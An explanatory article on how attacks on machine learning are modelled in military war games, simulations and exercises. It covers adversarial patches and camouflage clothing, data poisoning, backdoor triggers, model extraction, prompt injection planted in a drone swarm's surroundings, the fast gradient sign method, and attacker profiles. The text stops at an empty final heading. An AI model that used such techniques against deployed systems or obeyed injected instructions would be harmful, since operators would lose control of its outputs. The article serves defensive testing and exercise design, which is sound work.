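# Attacks on Machine Learning in Military War Games, Simulations and Exercises

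## Attacks on machine learning and the kinds of military exercise

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of making a learning system fail through its inputs, its training data or the model itself, and of defending against such attacks. Armed forces use machine learning to find targets in video, steer vehicles and advise headquarters staffs, and they expect to use it against opponents who will look for ways to break it. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO readers, pointed out that AI is most attractive where the ground is too dangerous for soldiers, which is also where the enemy has the most control over the machine's inputs. War games, simulations and field trials let a force meet such attacks before an enemy makes them. Shaza Arif, in *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article on the Australian defence site The Forge, calls it imperative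 that militaries include adversarial attacks in these exercises.

An attack on a drone that watches for people on the ground does not have to touch its camera or software. The camera feeds a detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage pattern in military colours to defeat such detectors. They printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, then used a drone to film someone wearing the clothes outdoors. They counted the attack as successful in each frame where the detector did not find the person. They report that the pattern kept working as the wearer's pose, the camera angle and the distance changed. In a digital version of the test, with the clothes rendered onto human figures, the detector they had designed the pattern against missed the person 93% of the time.

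*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes a cruder method used in the war in Ukraine, where Russian army trucks have been covered in white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explained that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. He expected any one paint scheme to work only until someone retrained the model on painted trucks. Nobody has established how well the paint works, and Newdick noted that it makes the trucks far more conspicuous to people.

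There is little evidence from combat. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) is a briefing on a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to attack real military AI systems and find their weaknesses. It stated that nobody had yet demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. Most of what is known about their military effect comes from laboratories and exercises.

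### The types of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The clothing that hid its wearer from the drone is an example. It belongs to a much-studied family called adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns computed to mislead an image-recognition model.

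Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or draws on when answering. Arif gives the example of a sonar classifier that, after training on tampered data, cannot reliably tell friendly ships from hostile ones. Crude poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, and ordinary testing usually exposes it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against. A language model that looks things up in a store of documents can also be poisoned after training, since one planted document can be enough to steer its replies. An intelligence assistant that searches a database of field reports would have this weakness.

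A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the earliest version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images. The model learned to connect the patch with the false label and then misread any picture that contained the patch. A military equivalent would be a vehicle classifier that recognises every tank except those with a certain painted symbol. Acceptance tests would not reveal the fault unless a test picture happened to include the symbol. The attacker must be able to interfere with the training and later show the model the trigger.

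Model extraction means sending a model many inputs and using its outputs to learn how it works or to build a substitute. An opponent who captured a drone intact might show its recognition software thousands of pictures and record the results. The substitute only has to perform about as well as the original, even if it works differently inside. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for another attack, because once they have a good copy they can take their time designing evasion attacks on it.

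Prompt injection places text or other content where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) records a proposal from a drone-swarm game to plant such instructions in the drones' physical surroundings. According to Vassilev and colleagues, injected instructions can disable some of a model's functions, make it summarise a source falsely or make it perform the attacker's task. The danger is greater when the model can use tools as well as write.

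### How a small change misleads a model

Evasion has a short mathematical recipe. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- **x** is the original input. For a picture, it is the list of pixel values.
- **L** is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to make the loss small.
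- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It contains one number per pixel: the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.
- **sign** discards the size of each of those numbers and keeps the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 for a pixel that makes no difference).
- **ε** is the distance by which every pixel moves.
- **x′** is the altered picture, in which each pixel has become slightly brighter or darker, whichever makes the model more wrong.

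The attack is close to training in reverse. The weights stay as they are, and the input changes to push the loss up.

A linear model shows why changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products to get a score. Suppose it reports a person whenever the score is above zero, and suppose its input is a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which makes 10,000 inputs, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.0001 on average, which is negligible. But all 10,000 shifts push the same way, so together they lower it by

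10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, and the model no longer detects a person. In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore move the score further in a picture with more pixels, without changing any pixel by more than before.

Random noise of the same strength moves the score very little, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If all the weights in the example had the same size, random shifts of 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the computed shifts do. Good performance in fog, dust or poor light is therefore weak evidence of good performance against an opponent.

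Goodfellow and colleagues tried the recipe on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. On GoogLeNet, a deep image-recognition network, they changed the classification of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original picture and its altered version do not lie in the same linear region of a deep network, and that the network bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear model but only an intuition for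 a deep network, although the recipe works on both.

An attacker in the field cannot adjust individual pixels inside an enemy's camera, so a physical attack makes visible changes to a surface the attacker controls. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure for clothing. A computer pastes a trial pattern onto every person in a collection of photographs, runs the target detector, and alters the pattern to lower the detection scores, repeating these steps until the scores stop falling. The makers then print repeated copies of the pattern on cloth and make clothes from it.

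The pattern also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so designers vary these conditions while computing it. When Yan and colleagues did not vary the apparent size, their success rate in digital tests dropped from 93% to 59%. Success rates also need to be compared with a baseline. In *AdvTiles*, a project with members from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) hid a digital figure from one detector 97.5% of the time, while random camouflage hid it 12.8% of the time.

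### What the attacker knows about the model

Those high figures come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. Testers use these attacks to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A wartime enemy will usually be closer to this position.

Transfer connects the two. An attacker can build a white-box attack on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real target, as it often does. The pattern that Yan and colleagues computed against one detector, Faster R-CNN, hid the wearer from seven others at rates between 40% and 96%. A second pattern, computed against a different detector, had a rate of only 14% on the detector where it worked least well. Wang and colleagues found a similar spread, with one of their patterns scoring 97% and 63%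 on two detectors it was not computed against. An exercise that assumes a laboratory attack will transfer may greatly overstate or understate the attack's effect.

### Four settings for an exercise

A war game is a structured contest in which people make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and umpires, known as the white cell, run the event. Adjudication means deciding what a player's action achieves, whether by umpires, rules or a computer. Attacks on machine learning appear in four settings, which differ mainly in how much of the attacked system is real and who or what adjudicates.

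In a **tabletop game**, only the players and their decisions are real. The drones, the model, the terrain and the attack exist as descriptions, maps and diagrams, and umpires decide the results from rules or their own judgement. Military Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases* (2025) describes a typical game, in which the defenders of bases in Texas and Hawaii faced drones approaching at various heights and from various directions. The game involved no attack on an AI system and explored which command should coordinate the defence and how agencies could share data. Tabletop games suit such questions but are much weaker on technical ones. When the red team in the game run by Walsh and colleagues proposed to hide intruders with adversarial patches, the organisers had to leave the outcome open until someone could test it in practice.

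**Computer simulation.** The model under attack can have the same software and weights that a vehicle would carry. A program simulates the sensors, vehicles, weather and ground, and its rules decide what happens. Because the program can run thousands of times, it yields statistics that a tabletop game cannot, but the results are only as good as the rules. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) presents a simulated attacker that watches a robot patrol for a limited time and then chooses when to strike. The paper adds that this is no substitute for red-teaming a whole security system, where an intruder could also exploit the guards, the network and the fences.

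**Live field trial.** Real vehicles carry real sensors and software over real ground. The trial tests the complete AI-enabled system, including its data links and operators. Only the enemy is artificial. An AI red team plays this part by attacking the system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Safety rules limit what the team may do. Physical events settle the outcome, such as whether a vehicle reached its goal and at what speed, although the organisers still choose what to measure. The SABER programme works this way. A live trial need not involve an attack on AI. *Learning Under Fire at Home* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a rehearsal at Eglin Air Force Base in which special operators flew commercial quadcopters in a layered assault. The rehearsal exposed poor integration among the defenders' tools.

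In a **staff exercise**, a headquarters staff responds to a fictional war using its normal procedures and often its normal software. The organisers introduce events or information, called injects, as the exercise runs, and the white cell decides what the staff's orders achieve. An attack on machine learning can also be an inject, such as a corrupted data feed or a tampered model whose advice looks normal. Staff exercises are well suited to studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, because they put working officers under something like their usual pressure.

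### Which attacks count

Military exercises use AI in many roles, most of them unrelated to attacks on machine learning. DARPA's classification, which Bastian presented for the SABER programme, separates the cases by an attack's vector (the method the attacker uses) and its effect (what goes wrong as a result). The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Cyber or electronic vector | AI vector |
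|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the AI** | Included: breaking into a database to poison a model's training data | Included: wearing a computed pattern that a detector misreads |
| **Effect on the wider system** | Excluded: jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot | Excluded: using a language model to write malware that shuts down a network |

Whether an act counts as an attack on AI depends on its effect. Swapping the files a model will be trained on counts, even if the burglar who does it knows nothing about machine learning, but using the best available language model to hack an ordinary computer network does not.

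Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower scope than DARPA and leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity. DARPA's wider scope fits military exercises better, since a real opponent would use whatever way in was easiest. Bastian marked eight such ways in along the path from sensor to deployed model. Some target the machine learning itself, such as a backdoor trigger or a patch. Others are closer to sabotage, such as interfering with a sensor or corrupting the feed between the sensor and the data store.

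Some cases are borderline. Jamming a drone's satellite navigation is conventional electronic warfare if the drone only loses its position. If the same transmitter feeds false positions to a learned planner, which then steers the drone off course, the attack has affected the AI. A language model that drafts a staff's plans or plays the enemy commander is outside the subject unless someone in the exercise attacks it.

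## Defining the attacker: aims, access and knowledge

An attack that succeeds in one exercise can fail in the next because the organisers assumed a different attacker. For example, a printed pattern may fool a detector that the red team has studied for months but not one it has never seen. Organisers therefore need a short attacker profile before play starts, stating what the red team wants, where it can access the system, what it knows about the model, and how much time and money it has.

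### What the attacker wants

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical red force protecting a valuable asset from blue's surveillance. Blue collects far more material than people can look at, so AI systems search it and analysts check whatever the systems flag. Red can hide the asset so that the system misses it (a false negative), or set out decoys so that the system reports something that is not there (a false positive).

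Hiding has to work almost all the time. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a pattern on a moving vehicle succeeded in 99% of video frames, blue's AI would still recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds (100 frames at 30 frames a second), often enough for a program to track it. That interval is an average, and because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, the failures probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

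A decoy helps red as soon as an analyst spends a minute on it, and with enough decoys the aim becomes delay. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists slowing a system down and flooding it with false positives among the things attackers now try to do to AI. Smith and Ingram add that unreliable outputs erode trust, which may be what an attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues treat a flood of decoys as useful to red only until blue has to ignore the AI, but a red team that aims to discredit the system succeeds at that point. Blue's analysts go back to watching a small fraction of the footage by eye, and they may not switch the detector on again even after a software fix.

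Umpires should also choose what to count according to the attacker's aim. If they score only missed detections, a successful decoy campaign will look like a failure. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They did not study decoys, so their conclusion does not justify leaving decoys out of an exercise.

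### Eight ways in

Bastian's diagram for the SABER programme shows data moving from sensors into storage, through model training and packaging, and then to where the model runs. It marks eight points where an attacker could interfere.

1. Manipulate the environment to poison the training data. The attacker stages what blue's sensors will record. An army could park its launchers under striped tarpaulins for months, in view of enemy drones, so that a model trained on the footage learns to look for the stripes. On the day of the attack it takes the tarpaulins off.
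2. Manipulate the sensors directly. Someone could point a laser at a camera, or tamper with the camera before delivery.
3. Corrupt the feed from the sensors to the data store. The camera works properly, but the attacker alters or replaces the footage on its way.
4. Enter the database to poison the data. An intruder can change the stored pictures or their labels. Smith and Ingram cite research in which changing labels alone was enough to plant a backdoor.
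5. Manipulate the model itself. The attacker edits the weights or swaps the whole file. Researchers have built models in which compression sets off the planted behaviour, according to Smith and Ingram. Compression is a common step before a model goes onto a small device such as a drone's computer.
6. Degrade the inference feed. Inference means running a trained model on new data. By delaying or distorting the live pictures, the attacker spoils the model's answers while leaving the model intact.
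7. Probe the model to extract information or recreate its training data. Besides helping with later attacks, this could show an army which of its vehicles the enemy has photographed.
8. Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch in operation. Only the trigger needs earlier access, to plant the backdoor.

Interfering early can have a lasting effect, but the attacker has to wait a long time for it and may never learn whether it worked. The tarpaulin trick depends on blue recording the launchers, training on the footage and fielding the resulting model before the war. A patch works immediately, but perhaps only until blue retrains the model. In a three-day exercise that starts from nothing, red has no time for most kinds of poisoning. Organisers who want to include poisoning have to declare that it happened beforehand, which means they also decide that it succeeded.

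Whether the attacker has network access affects the game more than any other choice. Zhang and colleagues gave their red force no way into blue's network, because an intruder who could alter the images there could also launch a more destructive attack. Smith and Ingram argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically computed attacks, assuming the attacker has cyber access. But breaking into a military network may be the hardest part of the operation, and a white cell that simply grants that access has decided much of the contest.

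### What knowledge is worth

White-box and black-box attacks are the two ends of a range, and most real enemies would fall somewhere between. Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of attacker knowledge across this range. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and it labelled 73% of its test pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at each level of knowledge. When the red side lacked the model itself, it trained a substitute, computed the attack on that and relied on the attack transferring to the original model. In the table, "architecture" means the layout of the network's layers.

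| What red had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with every weight | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 63 | 10% |
| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Full knowledge of blue's classifier let red lower its accuracy by only ten percentage points more than no knowledge did. Without that knowledge, red's black-box attack still cut blue's accuracy to 18%, which is too low to be useful when random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the pictures used to train red's substitute model, to simulate red having worse cameras than blue, the black-box attack left blue with 20% accuracy instead of 18%.

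Secrecy therefore protected blue very little in this test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence against theft, in which blue splits its training data, trains a model on each part and keeps spares to swap in if red steals the one in use. Under the black-box attack, each of three models trained on a third of the data kept only 10–12% accuracy, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. Swapping in a spare was only two to four percentage points better than leaving the stolen model in place. Another defence shuffled the pixels of every input in a way that red could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective whatever red knew, but lowered blue's own accuracy by 20%.

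The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed with partial knowledge, and organisers can use its method to measure how much protection each secret provides. However, its numbers should not go into a rulebook. The attack altered every pixel, which a physical attack cannot do. The classifier only had to label a small picture, whereas a military detector must first find the vehicle in a large scene. The one-point difference between knowing the architecture and knowing the data is also too small to show which blue should guard more closely. Zhang and colleagues warned that results may vary by case and recommended that the Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it actually uses.

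Transfer varied much more in the 2026 tests by Yan and colleagues, whose camouflage patterns hid people almost every time from some object detectors they were not designed against, but only rarely from others. An attacker without access to the target model will often not know which result to expect until the attack is under way. These results come from research detectors, and armies keep their own models secret. Where organisers cannot test an attack on the real system, they would do better to draw its success rate at random from a wide range than to fix one number.

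The profile also has to state how many attempts the red team gets. Smith and Ingram describe black-box methods in which the attacker repeatedly submits an input, looks at the output and refines the input. A red team can do this with a captured drone, but not if it learns only whether a missile arrived.

### Time and money

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on AI to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. Success depended on how fast a force noticed that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued a new one. They estimated that if an AI system were attacked, blue would need days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to send out new software and weeks to train people in new procedures. They did not estimate how long blue would take to notice the attack. That time depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often somebody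 checks.

A Chinese example suggests that the technical part can be quick. Xu (徐) (2026), in *从数据运算演进透视作战样式之变*, a report in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described a live-fire drill in 2025 in which a system's target-recognition rate began to fluctuate abnormally. Technicians arrived the same day and produced a new algorithm within three days. Xu did not attribute the trouble to an attack, and an army newspaper has a motive to present the army's engineers favourably. Still, the case gives organisers a rough lower limit for retraining time. By that standard, rules that let blue retrain its model overnight in a two-day exercise are generous to blue, while rules that never let blue retrain in an exercise covering a month are generous to red.

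The SABER programme counts time and money in its scoring, so its red team scores lower for an attack that was slow or expensive to produce. The red team still has more time and access than most wartime enemies would. Under the plan that Bastian presented, each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and the blue teams give the red team access to their systems. These conditions are reasonable for a programme meant to find weaknesses, but its success rates should not be read as forecasts of what an enemy would achieve.

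Red should also be free to spend its budget on simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues judge that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide an object than a computed pattern. If the rules require red to use an adversarial patch where a tarpaulin would do, the exercise measures how well the patch works but provides little evidence of blue's ability to find the launcher.

### What Chinese military writers propose

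An exercise often models its attacker on a particular country. In *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025), Singer and Graham described Chinese thinking on "counter-AI warfare", which has three targets. Attacks on data feed in junk or corrupted examples, or use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar and heat profile of another. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit a model's weaknesses and send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centres and communication links, and floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processing capacity.

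Singer and Graham trace the scheme to a *PLA Daily* article of May 2025, probably "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. ("Intelligentized" is the usual translation of the Chinese term for warfare built around AI.) Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) cite that article, with the date 20 May, in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. According to the newsletter's summary, Kang and Li expect opponents such as the United States to rely heavily on AI and call for asymmetric ways to disrupt those opponents' algorithms and decision-making.

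A February 2020 article in the *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2020) had already urged the Chinese forces to gain an advantage in the same three elements of data, computing power and algorithms. That May, another writer in the *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2020) warned that algorithms based on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war. Concern about China's own systems has continued. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found that they had high expectations of AI but acknowledged the risks of biased data and adversarial manipulation. One of the engineers whom Xu interviewed in 2026 said the team would not use a ready-made large model because it might contain a backdoor.

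The idea also appears in Taiwan's naval journal, where Chang (張), in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, recommended that Taiwan's navy use data pollution and tactical decoys against the PLA's own AI.

The Chinese scheme's attacks on data and algorithms fit the eight entry points in DARPA's diagram well, but its attacks on computing power have no entry point of their own. Flooding the inference feed comes close to such an attack. Organisers who build a Chinese red team from the diagram alone would leave out part of what Chinese writers recommend.

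All this is published thinking, which is weak evidence of what the PLA can do. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another *PLA Daily* article, explains that the newspaper's editors review its contents for alignment with military and party positions. An article there shows which ideas are acceptable, but it is not an order or a field manual. Singer and Graham also mention a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks as possible techniques, but listing them does not show that the PLA can use them. Procurement documents are slightly stronger evidence because they show what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found numerous PLA requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines and to counter space-based systems. Chinese companies already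 advertise some of the simpler equipment, including camouflage nets and an inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts.

The best evidence of what Chinese forces have practised is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, described in the Defense One article. The blue force, playing the enemy, fired on what it took to be red's artillery and seemed to destroy it. The umpires then stopped the exercise and revealed that blue had lost more than half of its own firing units. Red's commander had spread decoy guns and false unit signatures over the range, which deceived blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and blue gave away its positions by firing at them. Chinese troops have therefore practised deceiving a force that uses AI. It is unclear whether the decoys fooled the model, the officers or both, and armies used dummy guns to fool people long before AI existed. The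 account mentions no poisoned data, backdoor or computed pattern. A realistic profile of a Chinese attacker today would treat decoys and false signatures as practised skills, and poisoning and backdoors as ambitions that umpires should not assume will succeed.

### A worked profile: rocket launchers under drone surveillance

Suppose an exercise tests a surveillance system in which drones film a valley once an hour and a detector marks military vehicles in the video. Analysts check every mark, in order of arrival, before anyone fires. Red has eight rocket launchers that must survive for two days.

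Red aims to delay the analysts. The launchers move every two hours, so if the analysts take longer than that to reach a genuine detection, the launcher will have gone and red will not have needed to hide it. The umpires will therefore measure how long genuine detections wait before an analyst reaches them.

Red has no access to blue's network. It can attack only by the last route in DARPA's diagram, which is to place objects and patterns where the deployed model will see them.

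Red learned the type and resolution of blue's camera from a crashed drone, but it has neither blue's detector nor the training data. It trained a substitute on public aerial photographs and designed cheap flat decoys that the substitute classifies as launchers. Because nobody can test the decoys on blue's real detector before the exercise, the white cell draws a transfer rate at random and gets 50%.

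Red has six weeks to prepare and a budget for 40 decoys. During the two days of play, red cannot see the detector's output and blue cannot retrain the model.

The analysts can check 30 detections an hour, and ordinary traffic produces 20. Half of the decoys register on each pass, adding another 20. With 40 detections arriving and 30 leaving, the queue grows by 10 an hour. A new detection has to wait two hours once 60 others are ahead of it, which happens after six hours. From then on, the launchers are gone before anyone looks. Changing red's knowledge or its budget changes the result:

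| Decoys | Red's knowledge | Share that registers | Time until the wait reaches two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Has blue's detector to test on | 100% | 2 hours |
| 40 | Has only a substitute | 50% | 6 hours |
| 20 | Has blue's detector to test on | 100% | 6 hours |
| 20 | Has only a substitute | 50% | Never |

Stealing the detector helps red as much here as doubling the number of decoys. In the last case the decoys add only 10 detections an hour, which the analysts can handle, so the attack achieves nothing.

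Blue can also defeat the attack without changing the model. If its software discards repeat detections at a spot that an analyst has already checked, the 20 decoys that register in the main case produce 20 detections in total, instead of 20 every hour. The longest wait is then about 40 minutes, and the queue clears in two hours. Red would have to keep moving its decoys to restore the delay, and its profile does not include the soldiers and vehicles needed to do that.

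Several assumptions in this example help red. Blue has only one kind of sensor, its analysts work strictly in order, and it cannot retrain its model. Other assumptions help blue. Red cannot enter the network, test its decoys or watch the results. Most attacker profiles involve similar choices.

| Choice | Favours red | Favours blue |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Red starts inside blue's network | Red can only place objects and patterns in the open |
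| Knowledge | Red can test on blue's own model | Red never sees the model's output |
| Transfer | Laboratory success rates carry over in full | Attacks built on a substitute always fail |
| Earlier poisoning | The umpires declare that it worked | The umpires rule it out |
| Blue's response | Blue may not retrain or change procedures | Blue notices at once and retrains overnight |
| Blue's sensors | One camera | Radar and intercepted signals as a cross-check |
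| Red's methods | Red may also use nets, smoke and ordinary decoys | Red must use computed patterns |

If time allows, organisers can play the same scenario twice, once with most choices favouring red and once with most favouring blue. If the blue team loses even when most choices favour it, better intelligence about the enemy will not solve its problem.

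## Tabletop games: proposing attacks and judging their effects

Once organisers have settled on an attacker profile, they can find out which attacks such an enemy would think of and whether the defenders have thought of them too. A tabletop game is a cheap way to do this because nobody has to build a drone or print a pattern, but the umpires have to decide for themselves whether the attacks would work.

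Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) presented the most detailed example in March 2026. In their game, blue guarded the perimeter of a base with a swarm of drones. One human operator supervised the swarm through an AI agent, a model that can issue commands as well as produce text. The operator gave the agent an intention, which it turned into mission commands, and the operator received status reports and alerts through the agent. A computer-vision model searched the sensor data for people and objects, and a flight control system steered the drones. Red knew the swarm's purpose but had incomplete knowledge of how blue had built it.

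The US military already has a similar official format. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (Department of War, 2026) describes a "wargame-like exercise" with a leadership team, an operational team that tries to carry out a realistic mission, and an opposing team that tries to stop it by cyber means. The red team in the SEI game had a wider choice of methods, including costumes, thin wires and printed patterns. Walsh and colleagues wanted this breadth. They cite earlier SEI research which found that people who red-team generative AI tend to attack only the model and seldom connect their successes to real harm.

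### From losses to attacks: STPA-Sec

Both teams planned with STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use STPA to work out how a complex system could cause an accident, starting from the harm and working back towards its causes.

1. **Losses.** The team lists the outcomes it cannot accept. Blue listed death or injury, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information.
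2. **Hazards.** These are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One of blue's hazards was that the system does not detect enemy activity. A hazard need not end in a loss, since an undetected intruder may turn back.
3. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what sends commands to whom, and what information comes back.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command or message in the diagram, the team asks how it could create a hazard. It might be missing, or come when it should not, or come too early or too late, or stop too soon. One unsafe control action in the SEI game was that a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.
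5. **Attacks.** The team looks for ways an enemy could bring the unsafe control action about.
6. **Fixes.** The team chooses defences, preferring those that work against several attacks.

In ordinary STPA, the fifth step searches for accidents, such as fog or a dirty lens. Walsh and colleagues hold that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both. The method also catches failures in which nothing has broken, which a team looking only for faulty components would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that every AI in a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still produce a hazard.

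Red followed the same steps with some changes. It chose the losses it wanted to cause. It had no diagram of blue's system, so it used a procedure that Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh to work out what any such system would have to do: make a mission plan, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. Blue's design included all five responsibilities. Red then favoured attacks that would work on many possible designs, and listed the reconnaissance it would need to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

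The two teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death and injury first and sensitive information last. Red put sensitive information first, the defence of the base second, and people and equipment after that. If blue had spent its defence budget in the order of its list, it would have protected sensitive information last, even though red wanted it most. The teams' lists of hazards nearly matched, but blue overlooked the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

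### Three attacks on one alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of red's attacks in detail. All of them aim at the missing alert, and each got a different ruling.

**Disguise.** Red reasoned that drones guarding a blue base must ignore blue's own people to avoid constant alerts, so it proposed dressing its soldiers as blue's. The attack was ruled a failure because blue had planned to identify its people with AprilTags, which are printed black-and-white squares that cameras can read, similar to QR codes. But an AprilTag contains no secret, and anyone with a clear photograph of one can print a copy. The ruling is fair given that red did not know about the tags, though it might change in a second round if red copied them.

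**Ambiguous signatures.** The drones automatically investigate anything they cannot identify, which takes them off their planned route. Red proposed to place something unidentifiable in one spot and cross the perimeter in another. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded, though every component would have worked as designed. A better detector might leave fewer objects unidentified, but a more direct fix is a rule for when a drone may leave its route and which other drone covers the gap.

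For the third attack, red would put **adversarial patches** on its soldiers so that the vision model failed to detect them. Blue had considered two defences, adversarial training, which trains the model on pictures containing such patches, and processing each image to disrupt the pattern before it reaches the model. Nobody at the table could tell whether either would be enough, and the organisers concluded that the question needed a practical test.

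The umpires' three rulings rest on very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone who knows that the drones leave their route to investigate can predict the diversion. The outcome of the patch attack depends on how often a particular detector misses a particular pattern, which the umpires cannot work out by discussion. Walsh and colleagues found that a game can identify which defences need further research or testing. This is perhaps the most useful result a tabletop game can produce, because it gives a test team with a small budget a short list of defences to test.

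### What 21 attacks can support

Red proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to blue's system, blue had not anticipated 11, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues asked their audience whether red or blue had won.

Counting red's ideas does not settle that, because a real attacker will choose the best attack available, not an average one. A defence that stops half of red's ideas is poor if the other half includes a cheap attack, such as leaving a puzzling object in a bush. Blue could also anticipate an attack and still be unable to stop it.

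The published totals assign each of the 21 attacks to an outcome class, including the patch, although nobody could yet justify a ruling on it. They also mix attacks on machine learning with other attacks. Red's list includes planting a prompt injection in the drones' surroundings and corrupting the agent's memory with false alarms, but also jamming radios, draining batteries, and stringing wires less than a millimetre thick for drones to hit. The success rate of 10 in 21 is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks on AI succeed.

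Blue teams missed 11 of the 21 attacks that red teams proposed, or 52%, but the sample is too small to show that they typically miss about half. If the attacks were a random sample of all those that red teams might propose, a rough 95% interval for the true share missed would run from 32% to 72% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples).

Even that range overstates the precision of the result, because the attacks were not a random sample. Red chose them to surprise blue. Some attacks were also closely related. Luring one drone away and luring two at once are separate entries, for example, and another red team might have merged them or split them into five. If blue overlooks one idea, it probably overlooks the variants too, so the 21 entries provide less information than 21 independent trials would. There was also only one blue team, and its result may reflect its members' skill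 more than their method. Because no blue team worked without STPA-Sec, the game cannot establish how much better blue did than it would have done with ordinary brainstorming. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks. Blue anticipated 10 of the 21, but a second blue team without the method would have made the claim much stronger.

### How umpires decide

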